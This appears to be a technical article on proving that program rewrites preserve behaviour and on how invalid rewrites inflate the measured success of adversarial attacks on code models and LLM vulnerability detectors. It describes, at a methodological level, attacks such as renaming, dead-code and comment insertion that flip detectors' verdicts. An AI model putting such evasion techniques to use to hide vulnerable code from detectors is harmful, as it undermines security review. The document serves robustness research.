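In 1936, Alan Turing showed that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. A perfect equivalence checker would solve this halting problem. Let `q` be any program that takes no input and either finishes normally or runs forever, and compare these two Python functions:

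```
def original():
    q()
    return 0

def rewrite():
    q()
    return 1
```

If `q` runs forever, neither function reaches its `return`, so they behave the same way. If `q` finishes, one returns 0 and the other returns 1. The functions are therefore equivalent exactly when `q` runs forever, so a checker that was right about every such pair would decide the halting problem. For the same reason, no tool can recognise all dead code, because the `return` is dead exactly when `q` runs forever.

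This limit applies only to procedures that must answer correctly for every pair of programs, so proofs about particular pairs are still possible. For example, a one-line proof shows that `return a + b` and `return b + a` give the same result for all integers. A practical checker therefore has three possible answers: equivalent, different or unknown.

### Comparing the compiled programs

The simplest way to prove equivalence is to compile the original and the rewrite with the same ordinary compiler and settings, then compare the two output files byte by byte. If the files are identical, the computer runs the same instructions for both, so the programs behave alike in that build.

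In *Trivial Compiler Equivalence* (2015), Papadakis, Jia and colleagues tested this method as a way to find mutants that behave exactly like the original program. They compiled 129,161 mutants from six open-source C programs, including Git and Vim, with gcc at four optimisation settings. Of these mutants, 7.4% compiled to the same machine code as the original in at least one setting. Even with the strongest optimisation, compiling and comparing took less than three seconds per mutant.

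They measured how many equivalent mutants the method misses on 18 programs in which people had already identified 990 by hand. The comparison found 10% of them without optimisation and 30% with gcc's `-O2` setting. Optimisation helps because the compiler simplifies both programs, which can turn different source code into the same instructions. In a follow-up study, *Detecting Trivial Mutant Equivalences via Compiler Optimisations* (2017), Kintis, Papadakis and colleagues report 54% for Java.

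The C mutants changed operators, constants and statements but not names, so these percentages don't apply to renaming. A C compiler replaces the names of local variables with registers and memory addresses, which makes many renamings easy to settle:

| Change to a C function | Compiled output | What the comparison establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Rename the local variable `total` to the fresh name `sum` | Identical, if debugging information is off and no macro uses the name | The rewrite is valid in this build |
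| Rename `total` to `x` in the summing loop, so that it returns 0 | Different | Nothing, although the rewrite is invalid |
| Rename a global variable everywhere | Same instructions, but usually a different list of names in the file | Nothing, unless the researcher compares only the instructions |
| Insert `if (0) { int k = 0; }` | Identical with optimisation | The rewrite is valid in this build |
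| Insert a block behind `if ((n * n + n) % 2 == 1)`, where `n` is unsigned | Different, unless the compiler recognises that the sum is always even | Nothing, although the rewrite is valid |

A mismatch does not prove that two programs behave differently, because a compiler can translate equivalent programs into different instructions, for instance by using different registers. In the benchmark, about 70% of the mutants known to be equivalent failed to match. The method detected only 6% of the mutants that were equivalent because the change was in unreachable code. It should do much better on code behind a constant guard such as `if (0)`, which compilers can easily delete.

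A match between two compiled programs holds only for the build that produced it. Changing `char x` to `int8_t x` typically gives identical machine code on an ordinary PC, but it can change the program's behaviour on ARM Linux. Optimisation can also hide a difference in the source. If a rewrite deletes an unused division, the two programs may match at `-O2` because the compiler deletes the division from the original too. Comparing without optimisation is therefore safer for tests of vulnerability detectors, although it confirms fewer rewrites as equivalent.

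The comparison needs code that compiles, which excludes most isolated functions from Devign. In some other languages, names and line numbers cause additional mismatches. Java's class files keep field and method names and, by default, line numbers, so even inserting a blank line can cause a mismatch. Python's compiled files also keep local variable names.

### Asking a constraint solver

Clang translates C and C++ into LLVM IR, an intermediate language, before it generates machine code. Compilers for Rust and Swift use the same language. Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Alive2*, present a tool that compares two functions in LLVM IR. They built it to check LLVM's own optimisations (translation validation, in Leroy's terms), but a researcher could also give it an original program and an adversarial rewrite. The check would work as follows:

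1. Clang translates both programs into LLVM IR without optimising them.
2. Alive2 turns each function into a formula that relates its inputs to its return value, its final memory and any undefined behaviour.
3. A constraint solver called Z3 searches for an input on which the rewrite does something that the original does not allow.
4. If Z3 finds such an input, it is a counterexample. If Z3 shows that none exists, the rewrite is correct within Alive2's limits.

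Suppose a C function returns `a > b` and someone changes this to `a - b > 0`, as in the sorting method. Alive2 should report an input on which the subtraction overflows, because such overflow is undefined behaviour in C.

If the subtraction is the original and `a > b` is the rewrite, the check succeeds, because the two agree whenever the subtraction is defined and refinement allows the rewrite to do anything on other inputs. Lopes and Regehr's blog post *Alive2 Part 1* explains why this suits compilers. For adversarial tests, though, a researcher can run the check in both directions, which also catches many rewrites that remove undefined behaviour.

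Alive2 copies a loop's body a fixed number of times and ignores inputs that need more passes. It would miss an error that appears only after 32,768 elements, such as the one caused by the `short` counter in the sorting method, unless the limit were higher than that. It could also accept the faulty `while` loop that runs forever when it reaches a negative number, because it leaves out inputs on which the loop doesn't finish within the limit.

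Pointers cause a different problem. Lee, Kim and colleagues explain in *An SMT Encoding of LLVM's Memory Model* that, without further information, a checker has to assume that each read or write might access any object in memory, which gives the solver many cases to consider. Alive2 simplifies this by assuming that a function call never changes the caller's local variables, even if the called function has their addresses. When Lopes and colleagues tried Alive2 on 36 known LLVM bugs, it missed seven. Five involved the local-variable assumption, one involved an infinite loop, and one appeared only after about 65,000 passes through a loop.

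They also ran Alive2 while compiling five programs, including gzip and SQLite, and compared functions before and after optimisation. Adding up their results for the five programs gives these totals, without the few pairs on which the solver gave up:

| Result | Pairs of functions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Proved correct within the limits | 5,364 | 22% |
| Counterexample found | 84 | 0.3% |
| Ran out of time or memory | 5,934 | 24% |
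| Used a feature that Alive2 does not support | 12,840 | 53% |

The most common unsupported features were function pointers and some library functions for text, input and output. Each call to the solver had a one-minute limit, and raising it to five minutes increased the number of proofs by less than 5%. These results are for compiler optimisations in 2021, so the rates for adversarial rewrites today may differ, but rewrites of ordinary C code will meet the same kinds of obstacles.

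Even a single line of arithmetic can be too hard to prove automatically. For unsigned integers, `x / y * y <= x` is true whenever `y` is not 0, because the division rounds down. *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alive2 failed to prove this for 32-bit numbers within a two-hour limit. A dead branch guarded by `x / y * y > x` could cause the same difficulty.

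### Proving a transformation once for all programs

Checking each rewrite would be unnecessary if the transformation itself came with a proof, as verified compilers such as CompCert do.

Such a proof needs an exact definition of the language and of the transformation, including the conditions under which it applies. Consider a small language with only numbers, variables, assignments and loops, and a rule that renames `total` to a fresh name `x`. The claim is that at every step, `x` in the rewrite holds the same value as `total` in the original, and all other variables agree. The proof considers each part of the language:

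- An expression has the same value in both programs, because every variable it reads has the same value under its old or new name.
- An assignment stores the same value in both programs, so the variables still agree afterwards.
- A loop's condition has the same value in both programs, so they both continue or both stop. Each pass keeps the variables in agreement, and by induction this holds for any number of passes. If one program runs forever, so does the other.

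The proof for expressions depends on the name being fresh, so it fails for the summing function that returned 0 instead of 6.

Every additional language feature needs its own case in the proof or a condition that excludes it. In C, for example, a macro can turn a variable's name into a string, so the claim that renaming variables preserves semantics is false unless the renaming rule excludes such names. Complete proofs for real tools therefore take a lot of work, and Lopes and colleagues consider it impractical to prove all 2.6 million lines of LLVM correct.

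Alive, an earlier tool, automatically proves small local optimisations in LLVM correct. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2018) point out that it doesn't support loops and that more complex optimisations are hard to translate faithfully into its language. The translation matters because a proof about a rule doesn't cover code that implements the rule incorrectly. For example, a proof that renaming variables preserves semantics wouldn't cover a script that renames `len` to `size` by replacing text and also turns `strlen` into `strsize`.

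### A machine-checked certificate for each rewrite

Researchers can also require a separate proof for each rewrite instead of proving the transformation itself correct. Mandiga and Li (2026) do this in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, using Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs. A small component of Lean, the kernel, checks every proof.

They started from 185 programming tasks in VERINA, a benchmark of Lean programs with specifications. A script rewrote the programs with five fixed transformations. For each candidate, it created a file with the original and the rewrite in separate namespaces, so that both could keep the same name, and a theorem that they return equal results for all inputs. Here is a small example in this form:

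```
namespace Original
def larger (a b : Nat) : Nat :=
  if a < b then b else a
end Original

namespace Rewrite
def larger (a b : Nat) : Nat :=
  if ¬ (a < b) then a else b
end Rewrite

theorem same (a b : Nat) :
    Original.larger a b = Rewrite.larger a b := by
  by_cases h : a < b <;>
    simp [Original.larger, Rewrite.larger, h]
```

The last two lines are the proof. `by_cases` splits it according to whether `a < b` is true, and `simp` simplifies both functions in each case.

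Mandiga and Li had Lean try a fixed sequence of such proof methods, called tactics. It began with `rfl`, which succeeds if Lean can reduce both sides to the same expression. It then tried `rfl` with a different setting that some recursive functions need, and again after unfolding the definitions. If these attempts failed, it used `simp` with laws such as a + b = b + a, and finally tactics chosen for the transformation, such as `by_cases`. A candidate received a certificate if any attempt succeeded.

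| Transformation | Candidates | Certified |
|---|---|---|
| Store the result in a temporary name before returning it | 181 | 180 |
| Move the whole body into a helper function | 179 | 178 |
| Swap operands, as in `a + b` to `b + a` | 122 | 50 |
| Invert a condition and swap its branches | 32 | 32 |
| Move the `else` branch into a helper function | 18 | 18 |
| Total | 532 | 458 |

Mandiga and Li excluded the other 74 candidates but note that a missing certificate doesn't mean a rewrite is wrong. Of the 74, 72 were operand swaps, and 71 of those were in recursive programs. For example, a recursive function might add up a list by passing `acc + x` to the next call, where `acc` is the sum so far. Proving that `x + acc` gives the same result takes induction, which involves assuming that the two versions agree on lists of n elements and showing that they then agree on lists of n + 1. The proof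 is short, but the fixed sequence of tactics doesn't construct it.

The theorem compares only return values, which is enough for these Lean functions. A certificate for Python or C would also have to cover output, exceptions and changes to memory. Lean's code generator couldn't compile two of the 458 certified rewrites, so those two are not ordinary runnable programs.

The study's main question was whether an existing proof that a program meets its specification still works after a certified rewrite. The human-written proofs that came with 46 of the tasks still worked after 47.9% of the rewrites on average, but after only 4.3% of those that moved code into a helper function. Adding the helper's name to the proof repaired 51 of the 54 failures in that group. Rerunning an old correctness proof is a poor test of whether a rewrite is valid, because it rejects many rewrites that are equivalent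 to the original.

A language model can search for proofs that fixed tactics miss. Liao and colleagues built Trivet, which uses a model to complete a Lean proof that one piece of LLVM code refines another, while also looking for a counterexample. Lean checks either result, so Trivet rejects the model's incorrect proofs. On 148 LLVM transformations, Trivet proved all 74 valid ones and refuted 73 of the 74 invalid ones.

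Trivet's proofs can cover integers of every size and, by induction, any number of passes through a loop. But it supports only one simple form of loop and no memory operations, so it can't yet check most C functions. Proofs for the valid transformations without loops took about 11 minutes on average. Trivet also needed several minutes on 15 easier transformations, while Alive2 took less than a second on each.

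### What to do with unproved rewrites

These methods differ in which programs they can handle, how much they cost, and what a researcher learns when they fail:

| Method | Programs it can handle | Cost | If it finds no proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing compiled output | Code that compiles | Seconds per rewrite | The rewrite may be valid or invalid |
| Alive2 | Code that compiles to LLVM IR and uses only supported features | Under a second to hours per rewrite | A counterexample shows that the rewrite does not refine the original, but a timeout shows nothing |
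| Proving the transformation | The part of a language that the proof defines | Much expert work once, then a check of the conditions for each rewrite | A program that fails the conditions may still have a valid rewrite |
| Lean certificates | Lean programs, or languages with a definition in Lean | A run of Lean, plus several minutes or more if a language model searches for the proof | The rewrite may be valid or invalid, unless Lean confirms a counterexample |

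Keeping only proved rewrites keeps invalid ones out of an adversarial test, but it also removes many valid ones, especially from more complex programs. The percentages Mandiga and Li report imply that 78 of their 122 operand swaps were in recursive programs. Lean certified seven of those 78 and 43 of the other 44, so requiring a certificate reduced the share of swaps in recursive programs from 64% to 14%.

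This can change a measured attack success rate even if every rewrite is valid. Suppose that swapping operands fools a code model on 40% of recursive programs and 10% of the others. The success rate would be 29% across all 122 swaps, but only 14% on the 50 certified ones. The model would look about twice as robust because the proof method had removed most of the recursive programs. Filtering with Alive2 could have a similar effect by removing functions with long loops or function pointers.

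Researchers can reduce this bias by fuzzing the unproved rewrites instead of discarding them, and by reporting separate success rates for proved rewrites and for those that only passed fuzzing. They should also report how many of each transformation's rewrites remained unproved, and for what kinds of program.

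## How do invalid rewrites distort attack success?

This C function should return an element from an array of `n` numbers, or −1 if the index `i` is out of range:

```
int get(int *a, int n, int i) {
    if (i < 0 || i > n) return -1;
    return a[i];
}
```

Suppose a function returns −1 if `i > n` and otherwise reads element `i` of an array of length `n`. When `i` equals `n`, the function reads one element past the end of the array, so a vulnerability detector should flag it. Now suppose a transformation meant to swap the two sides of the comparison produces `n <= i` instead of `n < i`. The rewritten function returns −1 when `i` equals `n`, which removes the flaw. A detector that flags the original but not the rewrite is correct both times, but the experiment counts its second answer as a successful attack.

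If an invalid rewrite repairs a vulnerable function and the detector still flags it, the experiment counts the detector as robust even though its prediction is now wrong.

| Rewrite | Model changes its answer | Model keeps its answer |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The attack succeeded | The model was robust |
| Invalid, and the correct answer changed | Counts as a success, though the model may be right | Counts as robust, though the model is wrong |
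| Invalid, but the correct answer stayed the same | The model is wrong, but about a program that behaves differently | The model is right, but about a program that behaves differently |

The last row applies to models that identify a program's author, for example, because breaking a program doesn't change who wrote it.

Because an attack searches for rewrites that change the model's answer, errors from invalid rewrites don't cancel out the way they partly would in a random sample of rewrites.

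### The selection effect

An attack typically generates many candidate rewrites of a program, runs the model on them and keeps one that flips the prediction. If invalid candidates flip the prediction more often than valid ones, they make up a larger share of the successes than of the candidates. Invalid candidates could plausibly flip a vulnerability detector's prediction more often, since the correct answer may change when the program's behavior changes.

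Let e be the share of candidates that are invalid, f the probability that an invalid candidate flips the model, and v the same probability for a valid one. The invalid share of all flips is

ef / (ef + (1 − e)v).

Suppose 10% of an attack's candidates are invalid, and that invalid candidates flip the model's prediction with probability 0.6 and valid ones with probability 0.3. Out of 1,000 candidates, 60 of the 100 invalid ones and 270 of the 900 valid ones would flip the prediction, so invalid candidates would account for 60 of the 330 flips, or 18%. A researcher who checked a random sample of all candidates would report a validity rate of about 90%, but only 82% of the successful candidates would be valid.

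The size of the effect depends on the task and on what counts as success. For code summarisation, Du and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the BLEU score, which measures how many word sequences two texts share, falls to 0. Suppose an invalid rewrite makes a function return the smallest number in a list instead of the largest. An accurate new summary would still share the words "number in the list" with the old one, so the attack would probably not count as a success.

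### Filtering during and after the search

Suppose the hypothetical attack tries up to ten independent candidates per program and stops at the first flip. Each candidate flips the model with probability 0.33, so the reported ASR is 1 − 0.67¹⁰, or 98.2%. For every 1,000 programs, the search would go as follows:

| Result of the ten candidates | Programs |
|---|---|
| The first flip comes from a valid rewrite | 803 |
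| The first flip comes from an invalid rewrite, but a later candidate would have been a valid success | 154 |
| Only invalid rewrites flip the model | 25 |
| Nothing flips the model | 18 |

Without filtering, the researcher counts 982 successes. This count is too high because no valid rewrite worked for 25 of these programs.

If the researcher deletes the invalid successes afterwards, 803 remain, and the ASR falls to 80.3%. That figure is too low, because for 154 programs the search stopped at an invalid rewrite but would have found a valid one if it had continued.

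Rejecting invalid candidates during the search avoids both errors. If each rejected candidate counts as one of the ten attempts, the attack finds a valid success in 957 programs, an ASR of 95.7%. If the attack replaces rejected candidates and always tries ten valid ones, the ASR is 97.2%. Researchers should therefore also report which rule they used.

The difference between 98.2% and 95.7% is small because this model is so easy to fool. The distortion is much worse for a robust model. The table below keeps everything the same except the probability that a valid rewrite flips the model:

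| Chance that a valid rewrite flips the model | ASR without filtering | ASR with filtering afterwards | ASR with filtering during the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 98.2% | 80.3% | 95.7% |
| 3% | 59.8% | 18.5% | 23.9% |
| 0% | 46.1% | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, no valid rewrite fools the model, but the unfiltered attack still has an ASR of 46.1%. The table also shows why unfiltered tests make models look more alike than they are.

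Invalid rewrites inflate attack success more when an attack tries more candidates. Du and colleagues combine eight common transformations, such as adding a log statement or exchanging two independent statements, into one attack that generates 500 candidates per program. If each candidate independently had a 1% chance of being invalid, and each invalid candidate changed the model's prediction with probability 0.6, an attack without filtering would be counted as successful on 95% of programs even if no valid rewrite could fool the model.

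These calculations assume that errors are spread evenly across programs, but in practice they often cluster. For example, a loop conversion that mishandles `continue` fails only on loops that contain a `continue` statement, so some programs would have many invalid candidates and others none. This limits how many programs the invalid rewrites can affect, however many candidates the attack tries.

### What published attacks filter

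GraphCodeAttack, the attack in *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns*, filters out candidates with syntax errors during the search. It has a language model fill in the details of a piece of dead code, then parses the result with Tree-sitter. If the parser reports an error, GraphCodeAttack tries again up to five times. If the retries also fail, it discards the candidate before testing it on the model under attack.

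This is the right time to filter, but the check covers only syntax. GraphCodeAttack puts `false &&` in front of the conditions it inserts, so the code they guard shouldn't run. However, it also attacks Python programs, where an assignment that never runs can still break a function, as in the `price` example, and Tree-sitter would accept that rewrite.

Transformations can also be filtered before the search starts. *Evaluating and Improving Static Application Security Testing Tools for Rust* tests whole transformations on sample programs before using them, and uses the results to refine when each one applies. This avoids the selection effect for errors the samples reveal, because the decision to discard a transformation doesn't depend on any model's answer. Errors the samples miss would still be over-represented among an attack's successes.

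According to *Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models*, Strike counts a finished rewrite as a success only if it passes every check for its type of change. If Strike doesn't resume the search after a failed check, its attack success rate is too low, but only slightly, because over 90% of finished rewrites passed for each type of change.

Other attacks check very little. *CodeAttack* (Jha and Reddy, 2022) says its attack is concerned with how people understand code, not with whether it compiles or runs. Three people who knew the languages judged the syntax of its rewrites by eye and, on average, found 70% of the C# rewrites, 60% of the Java ones and 76.19% of the Python ones correct. These shares were higher than for two attacks designed for ordinary text. If the successful attacks had the same share of broken code, up to 40% of the successes on Java would not be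 valid Java.

### How failures enter the denominator

Even if two studies find the same invalid rewrites, they can report different success rates. Suppose the hypothetical attack has finished without filtering and a researcher then finds that 179 of its 982 successes are invalid:

| Treatment of the invalid rewrites | Calculation | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Never checked | 982 of 1,000 | 98.2% |
| Dropped from the study | 803 of 821 | 97.8% |
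| Counted as failed attacks | 803 of 1,000 | 80.3% |

Dropping the invalid cases hardly changes the attack success rate, because it removes them from both the numerator and the denominator. The attack succeeded on most of the remaining programs, since a failed search gives the researcher no success to reject.

In the HogVul paper, an example of the first treatment, Yang and colleagues divide the number of successes by the number of attempts and describe no step that removes invalid rewrites from either count. Cao and colleagues, who studied CodeQL, calculate their rate from valid rewrites only. They did not search for rewrites that silenced the tool, so dropping invalid ones was less of a problem.

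*Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* counts an attack as failed if the renamed code doesn't compile, or if the model refuses or gives an unreadable answer. These rules are conservative, but the compile check covered only one detector's sample, so elsewhere a renaming that didn't compile could still count as a success.

*Adversarial Robustness of Deep Code Comment Generation* (2021) multiplies the relative drop in the quality of a model's comments by the share of rewrites that compile. The product penalises attacks that produce broken code, but it doesn't separate the effect of valid rewrites from that of invalid ones. If broken rewrites cause most of the decline, part of that decline still counts towards the attack's score.

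The result of this multiplication also depends on whether the researcher measures validity among all candidates or only among successes. In the hypothetical case, multiplying the ASR of 98.2% by the 90% validity rate for all candidates gives 88.4%, while using the 82% rate for successes gives the correct figure of 80.3%.

Reporting only accuracy before and after rewriting can completely hide changes in individual answers. Suppose a model answers correctly for 60 of 100 programs. After rewriting, 15 correct answers become wrong and 10 wrong ones become correct. Accuracy falls by only five points, but the attack success rate (ASR) is 15 out of 60, or 25%. *Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (2026), a study of formal properties that language models write for hardware designs, therefore reports changes from correct to wrong separately.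 This measure also helps researchers decide which rewrites to inspect, because an invalid rewrite can inflate the ASR when it turns a correct answer into a wrong one.

### How large is the effect in real attacks?

The most direct evidence would be a comparison of the same attack's success rate with and without validity filtering. Neither the HogVul paper nor Sun et al. reports one, but Sun et al.'s data are enough to estimate a rough range.

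Renaming flipped CodeAstra's answer for 4.72% of the vulnerabilities it had detected, with renamings that didn't compile counted as failed attacks. In the compilation test, 9.1% of renamings didn't compile. If the same share didn't compile in the main experiment and all of them had flipped CodeAstra's answer, counting them as successes would have nearly tripled the attack success rate, to almost 14%. If none had flipped it, the rate would have stayed at 4.72%.

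The same 9.1% matters less for stronger attacks. Renaming flipped 31.09% of GPT-4o's correct detections, so the equivalent upper limit is about 40%. This matches the hypothetical table, where invalid rewrites distort the ASR most when valid ones rarely work.

### Rankings of attacks

Invalid rewrites can also change which attack looks strongest. A second hypothetical attack produces only valid rewrites, each of which also has a 30% chance of flipping the model's prediction. With ten candidates, it reaches an ASR of 97.2%. The first attack scores higher without filtering (98.2%) but lower if invalid candidates are rejected during the search (95.7%). Deleting the first attack's invalid successes afterwards would make it look weaker than it is (80.3%).

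Whether this could happen in a published comparison depends on the margin. The table below shows the share of the winner's successes that would have to be invalid to erase its lead, if all of the runner-up's successes were valid and the invalid ones were deleted afterwards. CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5 are three older code models, and the first four rows come from the GraphCodeAttack paper:

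| Task and model | Winner | Runner-up | Invalid share that erases the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection, CodeBERT | GraphCodeAttack, 40.1% | ALERT, 27.3% | 32% |
| Author identification, CodeBERT | GraphCodeAttack, 61.2% | CARROT, 48.5% | 21% |
| Vulnerability detection, CodeBERT | GraphCodeAttack, 77.4% | CARROT, 62.0% | 20% |
| Vulnerability detection, GraphCodeBERT | GraphCodeAttack, 79.9% | ALERT, 76.9% | 4% |
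| Vulnerability detection, GraphCodeBERT | HogVul, 91.60% | SLODA, 89.11% | 3% |
| Vulnerability detection, CodeT5 | HogVul, 97.28% | ITGen, 96.25% | 1% |

A fairly high error rate would not erase the large leads, but it might erase the small ones. HogVul's `switch` conversion loses fall-through in the paper's example, so an error rate of a few per cent is quite possible. The rival attacks may have similar faults, in which case they would also have fewer valid successes.

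HogVul's overall lead over SLODA comes from averaging over different models. The paper gives HogVul an average ASR of 92.22% and SLODA 90.31%, but HogVul's average includes CodeT5, for which there is no SLODA result. On the two models that both attacked, HogVul averages 89.7% and SLODA 90.3%, so SLODA leads even if every rewrite is counted as valid.

The number of queries is another confounder. Du and colleagues found that the attack with the highest success rate usually queries the model most often. More queries give an attack more chances to find both valid and invalid successes, so a fair comparison needs the same number of queries and the same validity checks for every attack. The Strike paper, for instance, states its success rule only for Strike. If the competing attacks did not have to pass equivalent checks, the comparison was biased in their favour.

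### Training on mislabelled rewrites

Researchers often make a model more robust through adversarial training, in which they add the rewrites from successful attacks to the training data with their original labels and retrain the model. If a rewrite of `get` removes the flaw but keeps the label "vulnerable", the model learns from a mislabeled example. Worse, the original and the rewrite differ only in the comparison that decides whether the function is safe, so the training teaches the model to ignore that difference.

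The number of such examples in the training data depends on how researchers choose them. The GraphCodeAttack study compares two procedures. CARROT's procedure keeps rewrites that changed the model's prediction or lowered its confidence, so it is subject to the same selection effect. GraphCodeAttack's procedure inserts code patterns at random into training programs with a probability of 0.5, whether or not they fool the model. With the error rates from the hypothetical attack, 18% of the added examples would be invalid if researchers selected rewrites that changed the model's prediction, compared with 10% if they chose rewrites at random.

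The usual test of adversarial training can hide the harm done by training on invalid rewrites. In the GraphCodeAttack study, a retrained model scores well if it gives the original answer on rewrites from the earlier attacks. If some of those rewrites are invalid, a model that has learned to ignore real changes in behaviour will have wrong answers scored as correct. The study found that retraining on ALERT's or GraphCodeAttack's rewrites helped author identification more than retraining on CARROT's, but it did not test whether invalid rewrites contributed to this difference. Invalid rewrites would do less harm in author identification than in vulnerability detection, because the author's name remains the correct label.

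Adversarial training can also worsen a model's performance in ways that mislabelling doesn't explain. Sun and colleagues retrained Llama 3.1 8B on all five of their types of change, four of which had produced code that compiled in every case they checked. The share of vulnerabilities it detected in unmodified code fell from 31.04% to 24.72%. To measure how much mislabelled rewrites add to such losses, researchers could train one model on all rewrites and another on the same number of validated ones, then test both on validated rewrites and unmodified code.

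### Valid rewrites also change predictions

Invalid rewrites cannot explain all the instability researchers have found. Hort and colleagues applied the 16 transformations that had passed their inspection to the Devign test set and ran two older vulnerability detectors, VulBERTa and PLBART, on the results. The predictions changed in 49% of cases, from vulnerable to not vulnerable in 25% and the reverse in 24%.

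The 49% figure is not an ASR, because it includes functions that the models had misjudged before the rewrite, so some changes corrected a mistake. Hort and colleagues also acknowledge that the 16 transformations may contain errors they missed. But suppose 14% of the rewrites were invalid, roughly the most that 20 clean inspections per transformation would allow, and all of these changed the prediction. Valid rewrites would still account for 35 of the 49 percentage points, so about 41% of them (35/86) would have changed the prediction.

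The result is surprisingly extreme, though. Random answers would have changed about half of the predictions, and many of these edits affected only white space, comments or dead code. When Hort and colleagues combined VulBERTa's predictions on several versions of each function by vote, its accuracy dropped from 64.71% to about 51%, which is lower than the roughly 54% achievable by labelling every function harmless. VulBERTa's accuracy on the original functions almost exactly matched the published figure, so the basic setup seems to have worked. A fault that affected only rewritten code, such as lost line breaks, could still have inflated the number of changed predictions.

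Newer models also change their answers after edits that are very likely to be valid. Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini, a model from August 2025, and 44.04% of its correct detections flipped under at least one of five types of change. Inserting a comment was enough in 18.34% of cases. Inserting one doesn't change what a C function computes unless the comment ends early, and the researchers excluded characters that would end it.

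Random variation is a possible but unlikely explanation. GPT-5-mini's users couldn't turn it off, but it would probably have changed at least a few of the model's 228 correct judgments that a function was harmless, and none of those changed after any of the edits. A better reason for caution is that GPT-5-mini wrongly flagged 54.4% of harmless functions. Some of its correct detections may therefore have reflected little more than a general tendency to flag functions, which a small edit could easily disturb.

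Mahmud et al. and Honarvar et al. checked their rewrites more directly, using tests and working solutions, and AI agents still did worse on the rewritten code. But obfuscated code is also hard for people to read, so the large drop that Honarvar et al. measured partly reflects a harder task.

Some tasks allow researchers to avoid the labelling problem. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (Orvalho and Kwiatkowska, 2025) asks language models to predict the output of Python programs. It rewrites the programs by, for example, turning `n % 2 == 0` into `0 == n % 2`, exchanging the branches of an `if` statement, or moving some iterations of a loop to after the loop. A researcher can run each rewritten program on the given input to find its correct output. If that output differs from the original's, the rewrite is invalid, but the researcher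 can still score the model's answer against the new output.
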